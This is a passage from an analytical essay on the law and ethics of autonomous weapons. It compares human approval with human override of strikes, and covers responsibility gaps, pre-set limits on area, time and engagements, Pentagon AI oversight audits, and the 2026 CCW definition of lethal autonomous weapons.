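Criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. The sergeant clearly had the duty. If he recognised the bulldozer in time to stop the weapon and let it fire anyway, he may have committed a serious crime. He probably committed no crime if he was still working out what the symbol meant when the time to stop it ran out.

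The captain is a better candidate, because he acted deliberately and had time to think. But he did not pick the bulldozer and may never have known it was there, so his responsibility depends on what he knew about the weapon and the valley. If he knew that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks, knew about the road crew, and did nothing to keep them apart, he was reckless in much the same way as the lieutenant. If he asked the crew to leave by dusk and one driver stayed late, he took a sensible precaution that failed.

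Suppose tests show that 1 in 50 of the vehicles the weapon attacks in such terrain is civilian. If it attacks 100 vehicles, the chance that at least one is civilian is about 87% if the mistakes are independent. A general who authorises all 100 attacks can be fairly sure that a civilian will die, without knowing who or where. A prosecutor could argue that she knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. She could answer that she directed every attack at tanks, and that artillery commanders also know some shells will go astray. The law is unclear, and the problem is harder for autonomous weapons because testers may have measured the risk beforehand.

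### Superiors and states

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a military commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. For example, a major could be convicted if she learned that her lieutenants were deliberately approving attacks on civilian vehicles and let them continue.

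But someone under her command must have committed a crime, so if the lieutenant made an honest mistake, the major has no crime to answer for. The problem is worse under override, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites two proposals for dealing with this. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias suggest a form of commander's liability for what autonomous cyber weapons do, and Rebecca Crootof suggests a body of "war torts", which would treat the harm more like a civil wrong than a crime.

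*State responsibility* does not depend on any individual being guilty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever weapon they used and whoever was supervising it, and must make reparation if that conduct broke international law. UN investigators could therefore find that the United States had failed to verify the school in Minab without first proving any officer's guilt. This makes state responsibility the most promising route in theory for the driver's family, but they would struggle to find a court that will hear a claim against a foreign army, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law.

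### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that deaths like the driver's may leave nobody to blame. His argument concerns weapons that learn, and so behave in ways their makers cannot predict. He argued that the programmers cannot fairly answer for behaviour they could not foresee and had warned about, that a commander cannot fairly answer for it without controlling which targets the weapon picks, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Writers call this problem the *responsibility gap*. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, "if anyone", is morally responsible.

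The bulldozer example does not fit Sparrow's argument well, because the captain could have known about the weapon's weakness. Wood compares the captain to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from. The soldier does not control where each fragment goes, but he chose the grenade, knew it might kill a civilian inside, and is responsible for that choice. But Wood assumes that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Sparrow was worried about weapons close to the ones Wood leaves out, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

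A more ordinary gap comes from dividing up the work. The engineers trained the software on too few examples of bulldozers. A tester recorded the problem deep in a long report. A training officer cut the lesson about it to save a day, and the captain never asked where the road crew was. Together these omissions led to a man's death, yet each is too small for a criminal conviction. Requiring the lieutenant's approval doesn't close this gap, since the same omissions can still occur, but it does mean that a named person approved the attack.

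The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human nearest the accident takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system and its builders.

Both arrangements risk blaming a person who had little control over the outcome. A reviewer is more likely to be blamed, because it is easier to accuse someone of approving a strike than of failing to stop one. Blaming a supervisor is usually less fair, because the supervisor had less time to act. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer in 2003, for not aborting missiles that were seconds from impact, is close to a textbook case of this unfairness, but nobody was disciplined in the end. Armies can be reluctant to punish their own people for mistakes made in war,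 and a death for which nobody is punished is closer to Sparrow's fear that no one will be held responsible than to Elish's that the wrong person will be.

Answering one of these arguments can worsen the problem the other raises. If an army answers Sparrow by making a named person responsible for every strike, it makes Elish's problem worse unless that person can really check the target and reject it. If it answers Elish by excusing its operators, it has to instead hold responsible the captain who chose the valley, the officials who accepted the test results, and the officer who cut the training. Much of the responsibility seems to belong to them under either arrangement.

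### Can a commander rely on a machine's estimate?

Now suppose the vehicle really is a tank, parked beside a house. The question is then whether the expected harm to the people in the house is excessive. The law judges this by the standard of the *reasonable military commander*, meaning what a trained and competent commander would have decided in good faith with the information available at the time.

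Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support systems turn this judgement into arithmetic. Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thinks the habit of treating it that way is older than AI. Her main example is the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking anyone more senior. The United States and some of its allies used such values against Islamic State. Software that estimates casualties in seconds makes it easy to check many more strikes against the same value.

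She also expects the estimates to change how commanders think. A commander who sees an early estimate of 3 may stay close to it when new information points to 12, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Commanders who always follow the software may lose the ability to judge for themselves, or may assume that it has already considered everything relevant. Dorsey accepts that these tools can also help protect civilians, but her paper deliberately focuses on the risks. She reasons from known human biases and presents no measurements of commanders at work.

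Shany and Shereshevsky cannot rule out that machines will one day assess proportionality more accurately than people do. They cite the lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen, who argues that the law of war does not require direct human control over weapons.

Much of this dispute goes away if one separates predicting how many civilians a strike would kill from judging whether that is too many deaths for one tank. Software with good data may well predict the number more accurately than an officer with a map. A commander can reasonably rely on that prediction, much as she relies on a weather station for the wind speed, if she knows what it is based on and how wrong it can be. She still has to judge for herself whether the deaths are too many, because that is a question of value that no amount of data settles.

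Even the forecast can mislead her. An estimate of three deaths might mean that three people live in the house. It might also be the average of a 90% chance of one death and a 10% chance of 21. If the cut-off is five, the strike passes in either case. But a reasonable commander would want to know what might bring 21 people into the house. If neighbours shelter in the cellar during air raids, she could wait until they have gone home.

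Staying under the cut-off does not make a strike lawful, because whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive depends on the target. Dorsey's objection is strongest when commanders forget this. Still, the value of the cut-off matters at least as much as having one. A cut-off of zero would protect civilians, since every strike expected to kill a civilian would go to a senior officer. The reported Israeli limits of 15 or 20 deaths for a junior suspect did the opposite.

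Dorsey discusses approval, where a commander is supposed to judge afresh but sees the machine's figure first. Under override, the captain has to judge before activation, when he doesn't yet know about the house.

### Does a killing need a human decision about this person?

According to one moral argument, a person should die in an attack only if another human has decided that this particular person may be killed. Shany and Shereshevsky review several versions. In one, a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so it treats its victims as objects and violates their dignity. In another, which they quote from the philosopher Peter Asaro, justice depends on human reason and cannot be delegated to an automated process.

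This clearly favours approval. Under override, nobody ever considers the bulldozer or the man driving it.

Shany and Shereshevsky are not convinced by the argument in this form. They ask how the decision to program a weapon to attack only lawful targets and then deploy it differs morally from the decision of a soldier at the front. The soldier may be firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters, which may have got them from software. Gunners have long killed people they never saw or thought about individually. Anyone who makes this argument against autonomous weapons should be ready to condemn much ordinary shelling too. Some of its defenders would condemn it, and would answer that one bad practice doesn't excuse another.

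A second difficulty is that the lieutenant decided only about "tank, 92%", not about the driver. Approval meets the demand only if reviewers see enough to know that a person is there and take the time to think about it. The argument does not apply when the target is a missile, because nobody is on board.

A related argument appeals to compassion. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. The usual reply is that soldiers also bring fear, anger and cruelty to the battlefield, and machines do not. Shany and Shereshevsky see merit in the appeal to compassion but want an argument that does not depend on soldiers being kind.

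### The freedom to hold fire

They start from the premise that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, a point Shereshevsky also makes about software that finds targets. Their best example is a story the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not feel like shooting a man in that state and let him go.

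Shany and Shereshevsky emphasize that Orwell was free to shoot or hold fire. A soldier may hold fire out of pity or principle, or on a whim. A weapon that nobody controls attacks whatever lawful target it finds, so its potential victims cannot hope to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky think a person in or on the loop keeps the freedom to hold fire, so they object to weapons that nobody can stop, but not to override as such.

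Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced death and suffering, that could outweigh the loss of discretion. They also concede that engineers might build weapons that sometimes hold back, which would weaken the argument, though they see few signs that any state plans to build them.

Orwell held fire because he could see the trousers, but the sergeant sees only a symbol. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the formal ability to choose is what counts, and that courts hold soldiers responsible for choices they made under terrible pressure. But a frightened soldier can still see the man in front of him, while a supervisor who has only a symbol sees no one to pity. If the freedom to spare someone is worth protecting, the person holding it needs a picture and some time as well as a stop button. This is more than Shany and Shereshevsky ask for, and more than many supervisors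 have.

They are less critical of decision support systems. An officer who relies on the software usually trusts it to judge whether a target is lawful, and she still has to decide whether to attack. This is a good distinction, but on a screen with one "approve" button, she answers both questions with a single click. If she has a long list of targets, she may not notice that she is also deciding whether to attack.

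### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The simplest argument for giving people a smaller role is that it might save lives. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that the law of war gives attackers and defenders the same rights, however unjust one side's cause, because this keeps both sides obeying the law and so reduces suffering. On similar practical grounds, some scholars argue that armies may, and perhaps must, use an autonomous weapon without close human control if it follows the law at least as well as soldiers do.

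If the machine really is better, this argument is hard to resist. The driver's family would take little comfort in knowing that the army had turned down a more accurate weapon to leave the decision to a human, who then made a mistake.

Invented figures can show how greater accuracy might be weighed against soldiers' discretion to show mercy. Suppose that over a campaign, soldiers would kill 50 civilians by mistake and spare 20 enemy fighters out of mercy, while a machine would kill 20 civilians and spare no fighters. Switching to the machine would save 30 civilians but kill 20 fighters whom soldiers would have spared, and even people who value mercy highly might accept that. If the machine would kill 40 civilians, switching would save only 10, and the case would be much weaker. Shany and Shereshevsky's first concession follows the same reasoning, that greater accuracy can outweigh the loss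 of mercy if the gain is large. They tell stories about mercy but don't estimate how often soldiers show it, so nobody can say how large the gain must be.

The accuracy argument also has weaknesses. A weapon with a lower error rate may not reduce deaths if it attacks more targets. People who attack 100 targets and get 10% wrong make 10 mistakes, while a weapon that attacks 1,000 and gets 3% wrong makes 30. And while a soldier with poor judgement endangers the people near him, a program that confuses bulldozers with tanks will do so in every copy until someone corrects it.

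A machine's accuracy does not by itself justify removing the person, since a good reviewer still catches some of its mistakes. The argument from accuracy supports override only when the reviewer has no time to look or when her checks add nothing. Shany and Shereshevsky take no side on whether machines are more accurate than soldiers. They assume that machines are more accurate only to show that an objection would remain even then.

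### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, reverses the usual ranking. He argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody supervises it, and that an officer may approve every strike without controlling any of them.

Wood argues that machines do not decide anything and only carry out processes that people have started. Control and responsibility therefore depend on whether the results follow from someone's choices and whether that person could foresee them reasonably well. Suppose a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one map square destroyed, understands the weapon, and sets it to do so. Each hit carries out the soldier's decision, and Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*. If it hits a bulldozer, and the soldier knew this could happen and had taken precautions against it, the soldier was still in control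 and is still responsible for any resulting death.

An officer who accepts whatever a decision support system recommends is in the opposite position, because she presses the button but has stopped making moral choices. Wood calls such software *will-offloading* and says people like her become "meat-robots pressing buttons". He thinks this happens partly because she sees the machine's recommendation first and then does all her thinking in response to it.

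Wood's argument applies only if the people using the weapon act in good faith and know its limits. He does not claim that armies ought to use unsupervised weapons, since doing so may be wrong for other reasons. He also accepts that some decision support systems improve officers' judgment, depending on design and training.

The argument is right that the last click is not necessarily the decision. But the comparison is between a thoughtful captain and a thoughtless lieutenant, and their roles could be reversed. The captain could activate the weapon without reading the test report, over an area that some other program suggested and for the standard two hours, while the lieutenant studies the video and telephones the road crew. In that case, the captain has handed over his will and the lieutenant has extended hers. Wood's distinction is therefore about how people use machines, and it does not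 correspond to the difference between approval and override.

Wood's idea of control is also rather thin. He writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control of the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. If so, showing that a weapon is under control does little to settle whether anyone should use it. A person's will can also change. If the road crew arrives an hour after activation, the captain may badly want to call off the attack, but an unsupervised weapon will continue to carry out his original intention. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the gap between release and impact does, but precautions taken beforehand can't be based on information that arrives later.

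Shany and Shereshevsky think an officer who always defers to software keeps her agency because she could refuse, while Wood thinks she has lost it because she never really judges. Which view is right depends on whose perspective one considers. The officer's power to refuse still has some value to an enemy soldier hoping for mercy, even if she seldom uses it. But it doesn't help a driver whose bulldozer the software has misidentified as a tank unless the officer checks the target.

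### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which Ipsos ran online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to killing. None of the six descriptions mentioned a person who could stop the weapon, so the answers do not compare approval with override, but they do show how people feel about removing the human altogether. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint.

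| Country | Appropriate: AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | Appropriate: AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agree: machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
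| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but it scored below the midpoint only in Britain. Small gaps between countries may partly reflect differences in how people use rating scales. Many people also gave no rating, including 326 of the 1,000 French respondents for the autonomous system.

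The best predictor of support for military AI was how good people thought AI was for society in general. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for military AI overall, but it went with lower support for the autonomous defence system.

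The last two columns are hard to reconcile. People in all nine countries agreed, mostly strongly, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet in eight of them the average person found a machine that does so more appropriate than not. This may be partly because it is easy to agree with a lofty principle. The wording probably matters too, because the question described a *defence* system attacking *enemy units* on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would have mattered more if they had described an offensive weapon. If they are right, many people hold the principle but make an exception for defence, much as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did when it accepted Phalanx and Iron Dome.

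## Limits set before the weapon is used

Wood's captain exercised nearly all of his control before the weapon was active, when he chose the valley, the hours and the precautions. Several researchers think most control over such weapons is exercised at this stage. In their view, the debate over approval and override pays too much attention to the last person who can approve or stop an attack, and too little to the designers, testers and commanders who determined what effect that person's decision would have.

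### Control before launch

Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Moyes, complains in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that people have misread it. She argues that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether it was a sling or a nuclear missile. People can control the rules and processes around it, such as who may authorise force and what they may delegate. She finds "the loop" unhelpful because it draws attention to trigger pulls. It can also lead to bad choices, since an army that insists on a person pulling the trigger may fire an unguided mortar when a more accurate autonomous weapon would have done less harm.

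Roff is right that a button press guarantees little. But people who want an override want to be able to call off a weapon in flight, not physically control it. A Patriot crew can do that, while a slinger could not. Roff's own 2016 account with Moyes included a way to intervene in time.

Cummings, the robotics professor and former Navy pilot, would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In Technology and Society, she proposes that a senior person certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Industry and the military would separately certify that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. One of her examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The maps were faulty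 and a review failed to catch the mistake, so a more attentive pilot would probably have bombed the same building.

Certifying that a weapon is better than a person takes a lot of testing. A weapon with a 2% error rate still has a 13% chance of completing 100 trials without an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. They also have to test people on the same task for comparison. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials.

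In 2019 Cummings thought machine vision failed her standard for moving targets, partly because it was bad at recognising vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes US Army software that trains on pictures from many environments to spot camouflaged targets. The Army has tried it with an operational unit and plans a live flight test. The article gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software would meet Cummings's standard.

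Cummings thought that a Tomahawk missile fired at a fixed, well-mapped target met her standard. As far as anyone has reported, the Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab went where people sent them, and the mistake was made when people certified the target. That supports her view of where the decisive mistakes happen, but it also shows how a certification can go out of date without anyone rechecking it.

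Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer, looks for human control across a weapon's whole life. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines a Reaper drone that a planner has authorised to strike in remote areas. It detects enemy fighters in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and sends an operator a request to fire. With one second left, the operator is still deliberating, and the drone fires without approval, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because that ignores the developers and the planner.

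Trabucco's example supports her argument well. The drone's designers made it treat no answer as a yes, which turned human approval into human override. Somebody also seems to have drawn the permitted area right up to the houses. At 60 kilometres an hour, a vehicle one second away from the houses is about 17 metres from them. A margin of a few hundred metres might have saved the six, depending on where they were, which Trabucco does not specify.

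In Just Security, Trabucco suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, and that commanders have more. Commanders don't need to be able to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets, but they do need to know how a particular weapon tends to fail. She does not claim that decisions at every stage add up to meaningful human control, so how much control is enough remains an open question.

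Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop "control". They start from *mission command*, a practice in many Western armies in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but let them choose how. They would give machines orders in much the same way. A machine could then keep working when an enemy jams its communications link, without waiting for a person at each step. Responsibility would stay with the commander, where armies already place it. In an earlier version, S. K. Devitt (2023) proposed that people write advance directives for a weapon, like a patient's instructions for future medical care.

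### What each limit prevents

All of these proposals need limits that a commander can set and a weapon will keep. Diplomats have written similar ones into the draft text at the CCW. Six are common:

| Limit | Example | Mistake it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only trucks carrying launch tubes | Attacking things that the sensors cannot tell from a target |
| Area | 2 square km around the last firing position | Attacking lookalikes in places that nobody has checked |
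| Duration | 20 minutes | Attacking on information that is out of date |
| Number of engagements | Three, then stop | Repeating one mistake many times |
| Absence of civilians | Open sea, desert, evacuated ground | Killing civilians when the weapon picks a wrong target |
| Self-deactivation | The warhead disables itself when time runs out | Leaving a live weapon for a farmer to find |

A limit on target type works only if the weapon's sensors can measure the feature that defines it. Sensors can detect launch tubes, for example, but not whether a truck belongs to the enemy.

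A weapon can enforce the next three limits by itself, with a satellite receiver, a clock and a counter, although jamming or false signals can defeat the receiver. It usually cannot confirm that an area has no civilians. Trabucco points out that autonomous weapons pose less risk over most of the sea and in uninhabited deserts and forests. But fishermen and herders use such places, so somebody has to check that the area is empty and watch for people returning.

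A drone needs a self-deactivation mechanism as well as a time limit because it still carries explosives after it stops searching for targets. No such mechanism is perfect, and a 1% failure rate across 1,000 drones would leave ten live warheads on the ground.

### Five civilian vehicles per square kilometre

Suppose a weapon hunts rocket launchers in farmland with 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistakes 2% of them for launchers. The expected number of wrong matches is

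area × vehicles per square kilometre × false-match rate

If there are 5 non-target objects per square kilometre and the software wrongly matches 2% of them in both areas, the expected number of wrong matches is 2 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.2 over 2 square kilometres and 5 over 50 square kilometres. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 18% in the small area and over 99% in the large one.

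Now suppose the weapon is limited to three engagements. In each case, the area contains five real launchers, and the weapon recognises them all and attacks matching objects in random order.

| Area | Cap | Wrong strikes, on average | Launchers hit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 square km | None | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 square km | Three | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 square km | None | 5 | 5 |
| 50 square km | Three | 1.4 | 1.6 |

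The main attraction of the cap is that the weapon can make at most three wrong strikes in either area, even if the software's error rate is far higher than anyone estimated. But over 50 square kilometres, nearly half of the strikes are still wrong, because the cap limits the damage without improving the share of strikes that are right. Shrinking the area does both. The cap also makes the attack less effective, since at least two launchers survive to fire again.

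Commanders can also get around a cap on strikes without breaking it. Twenty drones with a cap of three each are allowed 60 strikes in total, so the cap has to cover the whole operation. A cap on strikes also does not limit how many people each strike kills, and one of a drone's three targets may be a full bus.

Time limits matter because more vehicles enter the area the longer the weapon searches. If another 20 civilian vehicles drive through the small area every hour, the weapon will have examined 50 after two hours instead of the original 10, and the expected number of wrong matches rises from 0.2 to 1. A 20-minute limit would keep it to about 0.3.

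The 2% rate is the least reliable number in the example because it is an average over whatever vehicles the testers used. The true rate could be much higher at harvest time, when different machines are in the fields.

### Surrenders, school runs and a moving front

A commander sets limits before launch, using what is known or can be guessed at that point. Suppose a weapon has been hunting tanks for ten minutes when a tank crew climbs out and surrenders. The law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, but the tank still matches the target profile and is inside the permitted area, and the weapon has not reached its limits on time or number of engagements. Restricting the weapon to attacking objects does not help much, because the crew is standing next to the tank.

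A commander who knows that the village school closes at three can set a weapon to stop searching for launchers at half past two. That limit won't protect the children if the head teacher sends them home at noon because of the shelling. The front line may also move, so an area that held only enemy vehicles when the commander marked it on the map may contain the commander's own troops in captured trucks an hour later.

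Tighter limits help in all three cases. If a weapon searches for only 30 seconds, the crew has hardly any time to surrender and the front hardly moves. Limits can therefore replace a person at the moment of force if they are so tight that little can change, or if a surprise would probably be harmless, as with missiles over empty sea, but not for a two-hour search over farmland. Trabucco accepts that testing cannot predict every outcome, and she keeps operators in her scheme partly so that someone can stop an attack that is going wrong.

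For the longer hunt, the limits are useful mainly because they make the supervisor's job manageable. If the weapon has to wait a minute between engagements, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to review each one can review them all, provided the override window is also long enough. That delay matters little against launchers in farmland, but it would be fatal against a salvo of missiles. The supervisor can also respond to some events that the limits don't cover, for example by ending the hunt when the school lets out early.

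Meaningful human command is difficult when a weapon has to interpret its limits. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the concept with a hypothetical driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the route, the detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall aim was to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

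This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. A weapon that worked the same way might follow a launcher out of the permitted area and into a village, because the commander's overall aim was to destroy launchers. Approval partway through would not help the villagers. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act within certified bounds. For weapons, the software must never be able to relax at least the limits that protect civilians, whatever it calculates the commander would want. The army would have to accept that some launchers would escape across the boundary.

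### Limits on a list

Human approval involves a person at the moment of decision, but it does not limit how many targets the software nominates, how broadly staff define a target, or how long a nomination stays valid. A target list like the one Lavender reportedly produced has no equivalent of the area and time limits set for a drone that searches for targets.

An army could add limits by fixing the definition and the threshold for a campaign and requiring a senior officer to sign off on any loosening. It could also cap the number of nominations at what its reviewers can examine. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour shift, and any further nominations should wait until the next day.

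Nominations could also expire. If sites dropped off the target list after a year unless someone rechecked them, planners would have had to recheck the Minab school before striking it. Removing a site is a stronger measure than a warning, which officers can bypass. But a hurried analyst could still renew the entry without checking it properly.

Without such limits, human-approved strikes can do more total harm than a tightly limited weapon under human override. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, a reviewer who caught half of the wrong ones still let 50 through, whereas the capped hunt cannot make more than three wrong strikes. This comparison favors the hunt because it leaves out the reviewed list's 810 correct strikes and far lower share of mistakes. But it shows that the number of people who approve strikes is a poor guide to how many civilians an army will hit.

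### Ten Pentagon projects

If control lies mostly in design, testing and monitoring, it depends on the offices that do this work. Some recent evidence about them comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The review examines how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. This approach has six guiding tenets and a plan with 64 lines of work.

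GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the military services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to do so. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not. This result is harder to interpret, because a careful team may find more risks than a careless one.

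The central office was in worse shape. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

These results are weak evidence about American weapons in general. The department had reported 378 AI projects, and GAO warns that its ten are not a representative sample. Some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey ran in the summer of 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting, so the answers may reflect an unusually bad period. It covered the oversight of AI projects, so it does not show whether commanders in the field set sensible areas and time limits or keep to them.

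It is better evidence against relying on certification alone. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that an Air Force response included a complaint that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent enough. Testers can still measure how often such a model is wrong, but it is harder for them to work out why or to predict which unfamiliar vehicles it will misidentify.

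Weapons testing has gaps outside AI too. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that a separate GAO review found the Pentagon's policies did not fully reflect leading companies' practices, such as involving testers early and getting feedback from users throughout. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require formal plans for continuing user input, saying its policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators.

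The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but it had done neither by 22 October. Its leaders have prioritized speed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

Even carefully set limits depend on good monitoring. The commander who chose 50 square kilometres and accepted five expected mistakes was relying on a 2% error rate measured in a test. If that rate triples at harvest time, the expected number of mistakes rises to 15, and without monitoring the commander may not find out until people have died.

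## What laws, military rules and companies require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the law of war mentions neither approval nor override. A commander who sends a weapon to attack launchers across farmland must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but those rules do not specify what a person must do between activation and impact. Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether to change that. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which covers weapons under human override but mostly excludes those under human approval.

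### From the December draft to the September report

The talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 member states. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired its expert group, which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in September. The group worked from a "rolling text" that he kept revising. On 4 September it adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", provisions that a later agreement might include. The report is not binding and leaves open whether the later agreement would be a treaty.

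The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, makes a useful comparison.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated" combination that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention | A combination "operating together" that is capable of this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
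| Targets that people set beforehand | Setting the target's parameters does not take a weapon out of the definition | The same, with an exception if people chose the specific target or group |
| Making or buying weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Law that human control has to serve | International law, the law of war in particular | The law of war |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted |
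| Stages at which the rules count | Design, development and use | No mention of design and development |

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) is the source for most of the deletions, and it names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had produced fundamental changes at the last minute.

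In the 3 September transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why the ban on making unlawful weapons was dropped. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He thought the ban could return in later negotiations.

By July 2026 the text also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December draft had not. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed this requirement among the provisions that states had to keep, but the adopted report omits it. Some delegations had objected that these terms were not agreed in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. They were right, but losing this requirement is probably the most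 damaging cut for human control, because a supervisor with 12 seconds and a commander who sets limits two hours ahead both depend on knowing roughly what the weapon will do.

### Why the definition covers override

The definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon under human override meets it because the weapon fires unless its supervisor intervenes. A weapon that needs human approval to fire does not, since giving approval is an intervention.

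The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* likewise distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision support tools by whether they select targets without human intervention. SIPRI concluded that an earlier version of the rolling text would not cover AI decision support systems, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

Human approval would keep a weapon outside the definition, however poor that approval is. It could come from an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name, or from the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on.

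Weapons that can switch between needing human approval and firing by themselves are harder to classify. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read some understandings into the record before the group adopted the definition. He explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. A Patriot battery can fire by itself, so on this reading it is a lethal autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot. But the definition also has the exception for targets that people have chosen. The chair's remarks do not settle how to combine the two, but the most sensible way is to treat the battery as covered and the individual approved shot as outside the rules on autonomous attacks.

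The word "identify" could also affect which weapons the definition covers. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the group dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December, and delegations also disagreed over whether a weapon has to perform all the functions in the definition or only one. If it has to perform all of them, a government could argue that its drone is outside the definition because an analyst had already identified the vehicles in the area as military, even though the drone then picked which one to hit. To keep "identify" from narrowing the definition, the chair added the sentence about people setting a target's parameters, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

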